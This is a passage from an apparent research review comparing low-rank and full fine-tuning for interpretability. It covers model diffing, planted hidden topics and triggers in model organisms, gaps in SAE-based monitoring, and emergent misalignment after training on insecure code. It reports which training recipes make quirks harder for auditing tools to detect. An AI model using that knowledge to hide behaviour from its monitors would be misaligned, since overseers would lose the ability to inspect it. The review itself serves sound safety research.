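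Prasanth K takes this as evidence that adapters write in a separate part of the activation space. But in a space of 3,584 dimensions, almost any two random directions are nearly perpendicular, and two random 256-dimensional subspaces would have an average angle of about 77°. The study gives the chance level for the cosine as roughly 0, which is right for a single random pair, but the best match among 16,384 random directions would be about 0.066. So the two dictionaries are about as closely related as random ones, or very slightly more. This could be because the adapter's directions are unrelated to the base model's features, or because many of the new dictionary's features were rarely active in training and stayed close to their random starting directions.

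The study also compares reconstruction error. It divides the length of the error by the length of the difference vector, so a dictionary that always output zero would score 1. Gemma Scope scored between 1.13 and 2.46, while the difference dictionaries scored between 0.34 and 0.65 on new text. Prasanth K concludes that base-model SAEs may overlook what an adapter contributes, and calls this a "monitoring gap".

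This doesn't follow, because an auditor would run Gemma Scope on the adapted model's complete activations, not on difference vectors, which are unlike anything in its training data. An SAE adds a constant vector to its output, so when the input is too small to activate many features, the constant alone can make the error larger than the input. The worst scores came at layer 5, where the difference vectors were shortest, which fits this explanation. On another measure of similarity, where 1 means identical up to rotation and scaling, the adapted model's activations scored at least 0.935 against the base model's.

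The study also equates the difference in activations with the adapter's output, BAx. This is true immediately after a single adapted matrix, but several layers later the difference also includes the reactions of frozen layers to earlier changes. By layer 38 it was about 18 times as long as at layer 5. Prasanth K acknowledges other limits. The experiment used one random seed and didn't compare two dictionaries trained on the base model, and the adapted models gave the same answers as the base model on test prompts. The experiment doesn't establish that the monitoring gap exists, though the gap is a reasonable concern.

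### Reading the average difference

Like a transcoder adapter, a sparse dictionary can miss a shift that is the same on every token, even though this is the easiest kind of change to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) look for it by averaging. They run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they compute the mean difference in activations at each of the first five tokens, and they read the resulting vectors in two ways.

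One way to interpret a vector is to turn it into words. The logit lens passes the vector through the model's final output step to see which tokens it makes most likely. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt with a pattern of repeated words, so that the model continues with whatever word the vector most resembles. The other way is steering, which adds the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions. The researchers steer as strongly as they can while the text still makes sense.

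The experiments covered 33 model organisms, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had been trained on harmful advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training only on number sequences. For the cat model, Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When a model trained on risky financial advice was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks.

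To measure how much this reveals, the researchers gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained for. A grader scored each answer from 1 to 5. A score of 2 generally required identifying the broad topic, and 4 or more required giving specific details.

| Agent | Questions it could ask | Scored 2 or more | Scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
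| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Black box, no access to internals | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent given the differences did far better than the black-box agent, even though the black-box agent could ask ten times as many questions. But the method is much better at finding the topic than the content. Even with five questions, the agent given the differences got the details right for fewer than a third of the models.

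The readability seems to come from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by favoring baking on every input. The researchers tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along the mean difference with the base model's. This made the model worse on its fine-tuning data. Qwen and Llama models improved on ordinary text, as expected if the shift were a harmful side effect. A Gemma model got slightly worse on ordinary text, but by about as much as when the researchers replaced its activations along arbitrary directions.

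Adding ordinary web text to a fixed set of 40,000 documents about false facts weakened the traces. One web document for every ten about false facts reduced them substantially, and with equal amounts of each, the agent's average score never exceeded 2. However, a Llama model also learned the false facts less well when web text was added. Ordinary chat-tuning, which uses broad data, left little or no readable trace. The method therefore works best on models that researchers have trained narrowly for experiments, which are poor stand-ins for the models that companies release.

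### Same behaviour, different recipe

Weaker traces after mixing could reflect weaker learning. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) control for this by matching the strength of the behaviour across models. They fine-tuned two small models, OLMo2-1B and gemma-3-1b-it, to produce 61 models that each had one of three harmless quirks: believing false claims about cake baking, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. Within each group, they adjusted the learning rate and amount of data until the models showed the quirk about equally often on relevant prompts. Nearly all came within six percentage points of the reference model.

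Six of the seven training recipes were the usual kind, in which researchers fine-tune a finished model on example conversations, documents that describe the quirk, or pairs of preferred and rejected answers, in each case with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh added the quirk to the preference data from the base model's original post-training and repeated that whole stage. This is closer to how an unwanted habit might arise in a real product.

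The researchers mainly used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They also tried steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. With every tool, quirks were much easier to identify under some recipes than others, although the models behaved alike. The woven-in recipe was usually among the hardest to read. Otherwise the results showed little pattern, and a recipe that made one quirk easy to read could make another hard. Sparse autoencoders gave so little usable signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

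The largest effect came from distillation, in which a new model learns by imitating text from one that already has the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% in the distilled ones. The rate was 5.6% for distilled models whose teacher had learned from preference pairs. Two of the seven recipes also trained models to imitate conversations, so the text itself probably accounts for much of the drop. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that hand-made training data has an unnatural style that leaves a mark on the model, whereas a teacher expresses the quirk within otherwise ordinary answers.

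When behaviour was held equal, mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk much harder to read in two, much easier in two, and changed little in the other four. This conflicts with the results on narrow fine-tuning. Perhaps some of the earlier reduction came from weaker learning, as the Llama result hints, but the two studies also used different tools for much of their evidence.

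The spread seems unlikely to come from chance differences between runs. Retraining the cake models with the data in a different order changed the scores very little, although those models were already hard to interpret, so their scores had less room to vary. The models are small and the quirks benign, so the size of these effects in larger systems is unknown.

How easy a fine-tuned model is to interpret therefore depends on how it was trained as well as on what it learned. The adapter is part of the training method, and researchers have mostly tested constrained adapters on a single behaviour taught with a single dataset. Masiak and colleagues trained TopKLoRA and dense LoRA on the same examples, so their comparison is fair. But a backdoor taught through preference pairs, or learned from another model's ordinary-looking answers, might not form the same compact circuit.

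### Rebuilding the difference, or asking for it

Two other routes avoid searching through features. *Constructive model diffing*, the method in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tries to reproduce the fine-tuned model's behaviour using the base model and a few understandable parts. The researchers first train a small SAE, usually with 5 to 15 features, on activations averaged over each sentence of a reasoning model's chain of thought. Each feature becomes a category of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they then find a steering vector that makes the base model behave that way.

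The base model generates the answer while the reasoning model runs alongside it. Whenever the two predict different next tokens, the SAE assigns the reasoning model's activations to a category, and a small network sets the strength of the matching vector. The measure of success is how much of the reasoning model's accuracy gain this hybrid recovers.

The hybrid recovered about 76% of the gain on average for four models trained with reinforcement learning, while steering only 5 to 12% of tokens. It recovered about 11% for the five that had learned wholly or partly from written demonstrations. In controls on two of the reinforcement-learned models, choosing categories at random cut the recovery from about 77% to between 20 and 28%, and using random vectors made the hybrid worse than the base model. The researchers infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities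 it already has, and that learning from demonstrations adds new ones.

The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second. High recovery shows that these few vectors are enough, as long as the reasoning model determines when they are applied. Low recovery could mean, as the researchers acknowledge, either that the fine-tuned model has new mechanisms or that the search failed to find the right vectors. Ward and colleagues' rank-1 adapter, also trained on R1's demonstrations, recovered 73 to 90% of the gain from a full fine-tune. They used different data and models, but their result suggests that 448 directions spread across the network can capture a change that is too complex for 15 vectors at one layer.

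Diff Interpretation Tuning is the method that Goel and colleagues use to make a fine-tuned model describe its own change. They train a single rank-16 LoRA adapter so that, when they attach it to any of their thousands of model organisms and ask "What topic were you trained on?", the model gives its known label, such as its hidden topic:

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ loss(Mᵢ + adapter, question, labelᵢ)

The fine-tuned models Mᵢ stay fixed. For hidden topics, the researchers used 4,660 of them for training and 100 new ones for testing, and accuracy kept rising as they added training models. The adapter can also describe topics hidden behind kinds of triggers that were not in its training data. When the trigger was an invisible character at a random position in the prompt, its descriptions scored an average of 4.58 out of 5.

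The adapter failed to name the trigger. Goel and colleagues trained a version to report the three-digit code that unlocks the hidden topic, and it got 0 out of 100 right on each of five models. They suggest that this task may be harder in principle, just as it is easier to list what a program can output than to find the password it checks for. An auditor could thus learn that a model's hidden topic is basketball without learning what triggers it. Nobody yet knows how the adapter produces its plain-language answers, including whether it responds mainly to the changed weights or to the activations they produce.

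### Diffing compared with constrained adapters

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Coverage | Test of faithfulness | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained adapter | Base model and training data | One fine-tuning run | Everything the adapter learned | Remove latents and measure the behaviour | Learns the task differently from full fine-tuning |
| Crosscoder | Activations of both models | Training a large dictionary | One layer, shared and changed features | Patch features into the base model | Labels shared features as new |
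| Difference dictionary | Activations of both models | Training a dictionary | Changes at one layer | Patch features into the base model | Labels a change in strength as a concept |
| Average difference | Activations of both models on any text | Very low | Constant shifts | Steer with the vector, or remove it | Finds little after broad training |
| Constructive diffing | Both models running together | Small dictionary and steering vectors | What a few vectors can induce | Share of the accuracy gain recovered | A low score has two explanations |
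| Diff Interpretation Tuning | Weights of the fine-tuned model | Thousands of labelled fine-tunes | Kinds of change seen in training | Compare the description with a planted answer | Useless on unfamiliar kinds of change |

Which method an auditor can use often depends on what they have access to. They can't use a constrained adapter without the training data, which companies seldom publish. Every diffing method needs a base model to compare against, and that isn't always available either. Szablewski and colleagues note that many leading models have no natural reference version, and found that their reading tools did worse without one.

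Where both methods are possible, their weaknesses are nearly opposite. An adapter leaves none of its own change unexplained, but an ordinary fine-tune might not have made the same change. Diffing examines the ordinary fine-tune itself but explains only part of it. Even the best dictionary here left 12% of the gap in predictions unexplained, on one layer of a small model. Transcoder adapters fitted after fine-tuning are closer to diffing in that they also leave a measurable error.

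How the methods compare in data and computing depends on how many models someone wants to examine. Averaging differences uses five tokens from each of 10,000 texts, and a rank-1 adapter can train on 1,000 transcripts. A dictionary takes far more computing, and the labelled fine-tunes behind Diff Interpretation Tuning are worth making only for a base model that many people adapt.

A LoRA adapter could also be used to test a difference dictionary, because the researcher knows exactly which directions the adapter reads and writes. Prasanth K had everything needed for this test, with four adapters of known rank and a dictionary at each of six layers, but compared the dictionaries only with Gemma Scope's. Comparing them with the columns of B in the attention output matrices, which write directly to the main stream of activations, would show how much of a known change such a dictionary can recover.

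## Low-rank and full fine-tuning compared by weights and circuits

Diffing examines one fine-tuned model at a time. To learn whether an adapter changes a model the way full fine-tuning does, researchers can train a model each way on the same data until their scores match, then compare their internals. Two studies have done roughly this with LoRA, and their results seem to disagree. One compares weights and finds a clear difference, while the other compares circuits and finds that they develop in much the same way.

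### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular vectors of whole weight matrices before and after training, not those of the update alone. After full fine-tuning, each of the strongest vectors still closely matched one from the pretrained matrix, but after LoRA some had no close match. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these unmatched vectors intruder dimensions.

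A singular vector yⱼ of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if

maxᵢ cos(yⱼ, xᵢ) < ε

where the xᵢ are all the singular vectors of the pretrained matrix and ε is a chosen threshold. To count intruders, the researchers take the ten strongest vectors of each fine-tuned matrix, check each against this rule, and add up the results over the model.

The singular vectors of a square pretrained matrix span the whole space, so an intruder is a mixture of these old directions, although its name suggests a direction the matrix lacked. The squared cosines between the intruder and the old directions add up to 1. With ε = 0.5, each squared cosine is below 0.25, so at least five old directions must contribute.

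The study covered RoBERTa-base, a small text encoder, on six classification tasks, and existing fine-tunes of LLaMA-7B and LLaMA2-7B for chat, mathematics and code. In LLaMA2-7B, LoRA produced intruders at ranks up to 256, but a rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics had none. Full fine-tuning almost never produced any among the ten strongest vectors, even with thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9, which count more vectors as intruders. On code, however, the two methods looked very similar when the researchers searched entire matrices instead of the ten strongest vectors, perhaps because code differs so much from ordinary text.

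### Why low rank tends to produce them

Suppose an update adds λvvᵀ to a matrix, where v is a random unit vector and λ is larger than any existing singular value. Then v, or something very close to it, becomes the strongest singular vector. If training spread the same energy evenly over 400 directions, each would have a strength of only λ/20, and the original singular vectors could remain the strongest.

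In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) used a pretrained matrix to calculate how strong one direction must be to become an intruder. When they fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the updates were spread over roughly 385 directions in Qwen and 345 in Llama. The strongest new component typically reached only 0.5% of that threshold in Qwen and 0.8% in Llama.

They attribute this to the spreading, but that can't explain all of it. When an update is spread over 385 directions, its strongest direction is still at least a twentieth as strong as a rank-1 update of the same energy. The full updates were probably also smaller, or lay more along directions the pretrained matrix already used, which this measure leaves out.

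Low rank doesn't guarantee intruders either. Using the same recipe at rank 256, Xie and Alanwar found intruders in 91% of the adapted matrices in Mistral 7B, 8 to 17% in Qwen and Llama, and none in OLMo 2 7B. With the data and rank unchanged, halving the learning rate cut Mistral's share from 91% to 27%, while its GSM8K score rose from 64.6% to 68.8%.

This raises a doubt about the effect of rank in the RoBERTa experiments. Shuttleworth and colleagues set α to twice the rank and kept the product of α and the learning rate constant, so the learning rate fell 64-fold between rank 1 and rank 64, from 0.0012 to about 0.00002. In *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) derive that with this kind of scaling the best rate falls only with the square root of the rank, or 8-fold over the same range. The high-rank adapters may have had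 fewer intruders partly because their learning rates were low for their rank. The doubt doesn't necessarily extend to the LLaMA2 adapters, which another group trained.

### Intruders and forgetting

LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning in these experiments, even when the two did about equally well on the new task. But among LoRA runs on one RoBERTa task, models with more intruder dimensions had a higher loss on pretraining text (rank correlation 0.97). The number of intruder dimensions was not significantly related to accuracy.

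To test whether intruders cause the forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled down the strongest one in each matrix that had any:

W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)uσvᵀ

Here W₀ is the pretrained matrix, u and v are the intruder's output and input directions, and σ is its singular value. Setting λ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. The table gives relative changes in accuracy and in the forgetting that fine-tuning had caused.

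| Model and task | Rank | λ | Accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 256 | 0.3 | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 16 | 0.3 | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.7 | 0.0% | −33.2% |
| RoBERTa, entailment | 8 | 0.1 | −5.1% | −24.7% |
| RoBERTa, entailment | 1 | 0.1 | −18.7% | −13.3% |

As a control, scaling down a neighbouring singular vector from pretraining made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that intruders cause forgetting in LoRA models. But full fine-tuning caused more forgetting with almost no intruders, so it must damage old abilities in some other way. The two methods can reach similar scores but harm the rest of the model differently.

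The results are less informative about how each method performs the new task. At rank 256, weakening the strongest intruder dimensions by 70% had almost no effect on mathematics performance, so a researcher who interprets them might be studying a side effect. At rank 1 or 16, weakening them a lot also removed part of the skill. Interpretability researchers mostly use low ranks, where the skill and the side effect seem to share directions.

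Counting intruders is also a crude measure. *VeFA* (2025) found that a layer can have a moderate number of intruders that carry a large share of the update, or the reverse. Xie and Alanwar amplified the update only in layers above their threshold, then only in layers below it, adding the same total amount each time. In Mistral, perplexity on ordinary text rose from 4.9 to 9,340 in the first case and to 39 in the second. The difference was much smaller in Qwen, where perplexity rose by 4.2 and 2.7.

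### Circuits for arithmetic

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tracked how circuits changed during fine-tuning in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*. They chose tasks that Pythia-1.4B does poorly before fine-tuning: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples and linear functions. On sums with numbers up to 300, the base model scored 18.3%, full fine-tuning 79.2% and rank-32 LoRA 80.5%.

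Their circuits are graphs whose nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs, and whose edges are the connections between them. They score an edge much as Masiak and colleagues score a latent, by comparing a prompt with a corrupted version of it (for example, with the plus sign changed to a minus):

score = |(e_corrupt − e_clean)ᵀ ḡ|

where the two e's are the activations that pass along the edge and ḡ is the average gradient of the loss on the way from one to the other. The circuit consists of the top 5% of edges.

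Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit reproduces the whole model's performance F:

faithfulness = 1 − |F(model) − F(circuit)| / F(model)

It stayed above 70% on every task and above 80% on most, before and during training. To measure change, Wang and colleagues counted the nodes or edges that entered or left the circuit between consecutive checkpoints, averaged the counts, and divided by the number in the initial circuit. With LoRA, edges changed two to three times as much as nodes on the three tasks they highlight, and the changes slowed as accuracy levelled off. In an appendix, they repeated the analysis with full fine-tuning and found "highly similar convergence trends", again with more change in edges than in nodes.

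These measures show how much a circuit changes, but not which edges it ends up with. Suppose both methods start from the same 100-edge circuit. LoRA replaces the first 20 edges, and full fine-tuning replaces the next 20 with a different set of new edges. Their change rates are the same, but the final circuits share only 60 edges. Wang and colleagues don't report how much their final LoRA and full fine-tuning circuits overlap.

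The measured overlap between tasks gives a useful baseline. Of the 100 highest-scoring edges for addition and subtraction, 51 were also in the top 100 for multiplication and division, and 42 were in the top 100 for sequences. If LoRA and full fine-tuning shared half of their top edges on one task, their circuits would be no more alike than the circuits for two different tasks.

Even a near-perfect match between two circuits might mean little, because circuits for different tasks can also match. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for different tasks in Gemma-2 models, using the same scoring method. The overlap between two circuits (shared components divided by all components in either) ranged from 0.62 to 1. The circuit for Boolean logic was identical to the one for identifying a sentence's indirect object.

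### How both results can hold

An edge in these graphs has a single score, although the activations that pass along it are vectors with thousands of entries. Write d for the difference between the two activations and g for the gradient. If another model uses rotated directions, so that both vectors are multiplied by a rotation R, then

(Rd)ᵀ(Rg) = dᵀg

and the score is the same. Two fine-tunes could send information from the same head to the same MLP along perpendicular directions, and their circuits would look identical. An intruder dimension is precisely a change in the directions inside a component, so this kind of graph can miss it.

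Comparing weights has the opposite weakness, because it includes directions that the task never uses. Let N be a matrix with Nx = 0 for every input x that occurs in the task. The updates ΔW and ΔW + N then have the same effect on the task, though their singular vectors may differ greatly. On other text, Nx may be nonzero, and then the two models will behave differently. This would fit the pattern of equal accuracy and unequal forgetting, but nobody has shown that it explains the LoRA results.

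A better comparison would use units that are finer than attention heads and more closely tied to behaviour than weights. The adapter latents that Masiak and colleagues searched are fine enough, but a fully fine-tuned model has none. Directions in the residual stream are more practical because both models start from the same base. For example, rank-1 and full fine-tuning on insecure code moved a model in opposite ways along one such direction, and a graph of heads and MLPs might not show that difference.

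### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Differences in mechanism are hard to interpret if one model has learned less than the other. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) found that full fine-tuning did better than LoRA on new tasks in code and mathematics but caused more forgetting. The updates from full fine-tuning had 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter.

More recent work suggests that learning rates account for part of this. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduced the pattern when each method used only the rate that was best for learning the new task. With a lower rate, full fine-tuning also learned less and forgot less, and there was always a fully fine-tuned checkpoint that learned more and forgot less than LoRA.

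*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, tuned the learning rate separately for every condition. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times higher than for full fine-tuning. On instruction-following and reasoning data, high-rank LoRA reached about the same loss as full fine-tuning, as long as the adapters covered the MLPs and not just attention. Low-rank adapters matched full fine-tuning at first, then fell behind at a point that depended on their rank, which suggests they had run out of capacity. LoRA also did worse with large batches in some settings, and raising the rank didn't help.

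In reinforcement learning, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines attribute this to how little information the reward provides. In one experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems. If each attempt gives one bit (right or wrong), training provides about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million parameters.

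This result also shows that equal performance is weak evidence of similar weight changes. Full reinforcement learning produces updates of almost full rank, so a rank-1 adapter that earns the same reward must change the weights differently. The two sets of changes might still have the same effect on the activations that matter.

LoRA may come close to full fine-tuning more often than it matches it exactly. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) compared the two methods 72 times across nine models and four commercial datasets, sweeping learning rates for both. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss in all 72 comparisons, but LoRA typically achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. Increasing LoRA's rank stopped helping at around 64.

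Capacity can't fully explain the remaining gaps. *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (2026) trained vision models with ranks so high that the adapter had more parameters than the matrices it modified. Dense fine-tuning still had a lower test loss in every seed, even with each method at its own best learning rate. An adapter that large can represent any update, so the difference must come from training A and B as a product. In many of these runs, the two methods learned different functions even though both classified every training image correctly.

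### What a mechanism comparison has to match

A comparison of mechanisms should use the same base model and data, with learning rates tuned separately for each method. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which trained a classifier to recognise unsafe prompts, LoRA was 3.4 points less accurate at its preset learning rate than at its best one, while full fine-tuning was only 0.2 points less accurate. Someone who used only the preset rates could mistake poor tuning for a limit of LoRA. The best rate also differs between adapter designs. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that one LoRA variant needs a rate less than a tenth of ordinary LoRA's.

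The models should reach the same loss, since otherwise an internal difference may only reflect how much each has learned. But loss is an average over many predictions, so two models can have the same loss and still make different mistakes. Ideally, they would also match in their answers to individual questions and their behaviour outside the task. Shuttleworth and colleagues' models don't match outside the task, because they forget by different amounts.

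Comparisons of LoRA and full fine-tuning can also depend on the random seed. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) describes an early conclusion, based on single runs, that LoRA matches full fine-tuning only above a certain model size. That conclusion did not hold once the researchers trained three seeds of each. To show that the two methods produce different mechanisms, the difference between them would have to be larger than the difference between two full fine-tunes that vary only in their seed. Altaf's repeated full fine-tunes, which also used different samples of the data, shared at most about half of their strongest output directions.

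| Study | Task performance | Learning rates | Repeated runs | Internal comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttleworth and colleagues (RoBERTa) | Within about 1 point on four of six tasks | Fixed for full fine-tuning, swept for LoRA on one task | Five LoRA seeds on one task | Singular vectors |
| Xie and Alanwar | Described as matched | Varied for LoRA | Mostly single runs | Singular values and vectors |
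| Wang and colleagues | Close at rank 32 on most tasks | A different preset rate for each method | Five seeds for accuracy | Amount of change in circuits |
| O'Neill and colleagues | LoRA achieves 98% of the gain | Swept for both | Same fixed seeds for both | None |
| *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* | Full fine-tuning ahead at preset rates | Swept for both | 15 seeds per method | None |

The studies that compare mechanisms are less well controlled than the best of those that don't. Shuttleworth and colleagues, for instance, found similar numbers of intruders across five seeds, but this doesn't show that the same directions appeared each time. Adding an internal comparison to a well-controlled study would take fairly little extra work, because the training runs already exist. Researchers could take the direction in which LoRA shifts the activations on a task, remove it from the fully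 fine-tuned model, and check whether the new skill suffers more than when they remove a random direction of the same size. Repeating the test with a direction from a second full fine-tune would show how much transfer to expect when the training method is the same.

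## Insecure-code training under low-rank and full fine-tuning

Researchers can use emergent misalignment to test whether an adapter learns what full fine-tuning would. They train a model on one narrow habit, here writing insecure code, and measure how it behaves on unrelated questions. If an adapter and a full fine-tune both learn the habit from the same examples but only one becomes broadly misaligned, the adapter's constraint has changed what the model learned.

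Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by training GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole, such as an opening for a database attack. Nothing in the text mentioned the flaw. The trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that Betley and colleagues picked those eight questions because they gave interesting results. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

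All the open-weight models in that work were fine-tuned with LoRA. *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, by two of the same researchers, later listed full fine-tuning as untested. A reader commented that rank ought to matter, since a higher-rank adapter would have more room to learn specifically to write insecure code instead of a general "do bad things".

### The capacity hypothesis

Cundy (2025) proposed and tested a similar idea in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The idea is that a base model has been trained on plenty of text by and about malicious people, so it can already represent a character who would write sabotaged code. A fine-tuning method with little capacity can't build a separate skill for writing insecure code, so it strengthens that existing character, and the model then answers other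 questions as that character. Cundy calls this "method-acting".

The hypothesis implies that misalignment should peak at an intermediate rank. A very low-rank adapter should learn too little to change the model's character, and a very high-rank one should behave like full fine-tuning and learn only the task. Cundy trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on the insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds each. Loss on held-out insecure code fell steadily as rank rose. Misalignment was low at the smallest ranks, peaked near rank 50 and then fell.

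Cundy acknowledges that the evidence is thin. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and most of the effect came from two questions, one about making a wish and one about making a quick buck. Other questions followed different patterns. Misalignment also stayed statistically significant at high ranks, which it shouldn't if tight constraints were the only cause.

Two details of the method may have contributed to the fall. Cundy compressed the model to 4 bits for ranks above 192 to save memory, so those runs also differ in numerical precision. Models with lower loss also answered more questions in code, which the judge tended to mark as incoherent, and incoherent answers don't count as misaligned. Memory limits prevented a full fine-tuning run, so the sweep omits the case most relevant here.

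### The same data under both methods

Drake and Eberstadt ran that comparison in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, using the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B instead of the coding version. They trained it on the insecure code with a rank-32 adapter on every linear layer and, separately, with full fine-tuning. Both methods used the same starting weights, prompt format, batch size and 750 training steps. Each model then answered each of the eight questions 100 times, and a language model judged the answers.

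Across four seeds of the instruction-tuned model, LoRA produced 109 misaligned answers out of 3,200 (3.4%) and full fine-tuning produced 11 (0.3%). The pretrained base model showed the same contrast (1.8% and 0.06%), so the difference doesn't depend on the model's earlier safety training. In the instruction-tuned version, LoRA models trained on secure code gave misaligned answers at most 0.25% of the time, which suggests that the judge rarely mislabels this kind of text as misaligned.

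The rate of emergent misalignment varied a lot between seeds. With a fifth seed included, the LoRA rates were 4.8, 5.1, 5.5, 2.9 and 0.1%, and the full fine-tuning rates ranged from 0 to 0.75%. An experimenter who had trained only the LoRA run with the 0.1% rate would have reported no difference between the methods.

### Measuring movement towards a persona

To look for the malicious character inside the model, Drake and Eberstadt took the average activations on misaligned answers and subtracted the average on aligned answers. Scaled to length 1, the result is the persona direction, P. They then measured how far fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations on a fixed set of texts, giving a vector Δ, and compared its direction with P:

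cos(Δ, P) = Δ·P / ‖Δ‖

A value of 1 means the whole shift is towards the persona, and a negative value means part of it is away from the persona. The measurement used the same answers that defined P. As a check, it was repeated on 200 answers that the original instruct model had given to other questions.

| Training on insecure code (instruct model, one seed) | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, prose only | cos(Δ, P), original texts | cos(Δ, P), independent texts |
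|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | +0.17 | −0.03 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | +0.05 | −0.08 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.1% | 1.1% | −0.10 | −0.21 |

On the original texts, adapters move the model towards the persona and full fine-tuning moves it away. On the independent texts, every row is negative, so this difference in sign isn't consistent across the two sets. Full fine-tuning is lowest on both. In the base model, however, the signs still differ on the independent texts, at +0.12 for rank 32 and −0.18 for full fine-tuning.

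These cosines are small. A cosine of 0.17 is about twelve times the typical value for a random direction in 5,120 dimensions, but it means that only 3% of the shift's squared length lies along the persona direction.

The movement away from the persona also has little to do with insecure code. Full fine-tuning on secure code produced almost the same value, averaging −0.065 over four seeds compared with −0.073 for insecure code. A harmless control similarly showed that the rotation of rank-1 write vectors isn't specific to harmful training. The LoRA result, however, is specific to insecure code. On the original texts, a rank-32 adapter moved the instruct model towards the persona after training on insecure code and hardly at all after training on secure code.

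Drake and Eberstadt also tested whether the direction P can cause misalignment. They took it from one fine-tuned model and added it to the activations of another that shared only the pretraining. Misaligned answers rose to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction of the same size. In the original instruct model, however, adding P produced no misaligned answers out of 800, while a different persona vector at the same strength produced 11.5%. That vector, which came from prompting the model to play an evil character, had a cosine of 0.35 to 0.55 with P. P is evidently not the only direction that can lead to misaligned answers.

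### Rank, learning rate and dose

The table lists the six adapters from highest to lowest final training loss. The rates in the table fall steadily as rank increases, and the 7.4% rate for a rank-8 adapter is between those for ranks 1 and 32. This pattern agrees with Cundy's sweep at high ranks but not at low ones, where Cundy found little misalignment. Learning rate may explain the disagreement. Drake and Eberstadt repeated ranks 1 and 64 at lower and higher learning rates, predicting that rank 1 would always be worse, but it was not.

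| Rank | Learning rate | Final training loss | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, prose only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.254 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.198 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.179 | 3.8% | 19.6% |
| 64 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.155 | 5.1% | 8.1% |
| 64 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.145 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| 64 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.142 | 0.6% | 1.7% |

In prose answers, misalignment rises and then falls as the adapters learn more. The first adapter had learned nothing useful and wrote no code. Cundy found that misalignment peaks at a middle rank, which could reflect the same pattern, because a higher rank usually means more learning at a fixed learning rate. Drake and Eberstadt therefore describe the differences across ranks as a dose effect of rank and learning rate together.

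Dose may not be the whole explanation. The rank-32 adapter in the first table ended with a loss no higher than 0.144, about the same as the rank-64 adapter at the same learning rate, but it gave four times as many misaligned answers. That gap could also be due to chance, because each rank was trained with only one seed and results differ widely between seeds.

Schreiber and Goldstein studied the effect of training time rather than adapter rank, using rank-32 adapters on twelve open models. Where emergent misalignment appeared, the model had already learned, on average, 93% of the insecure-code skill. This delay fits poorly with the capacity hypothesis. If the model adopts a malicious character in order to write insecure code, the character should appear as the model learns the skill.

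### What the weight updates contain

Activations reflect everything downstream of a change, so Drake and Eberstadt also examined ΔW itself. For matrices that write to the main stream of activations, they calculated how much of the update's output lies along P, relative to chance:

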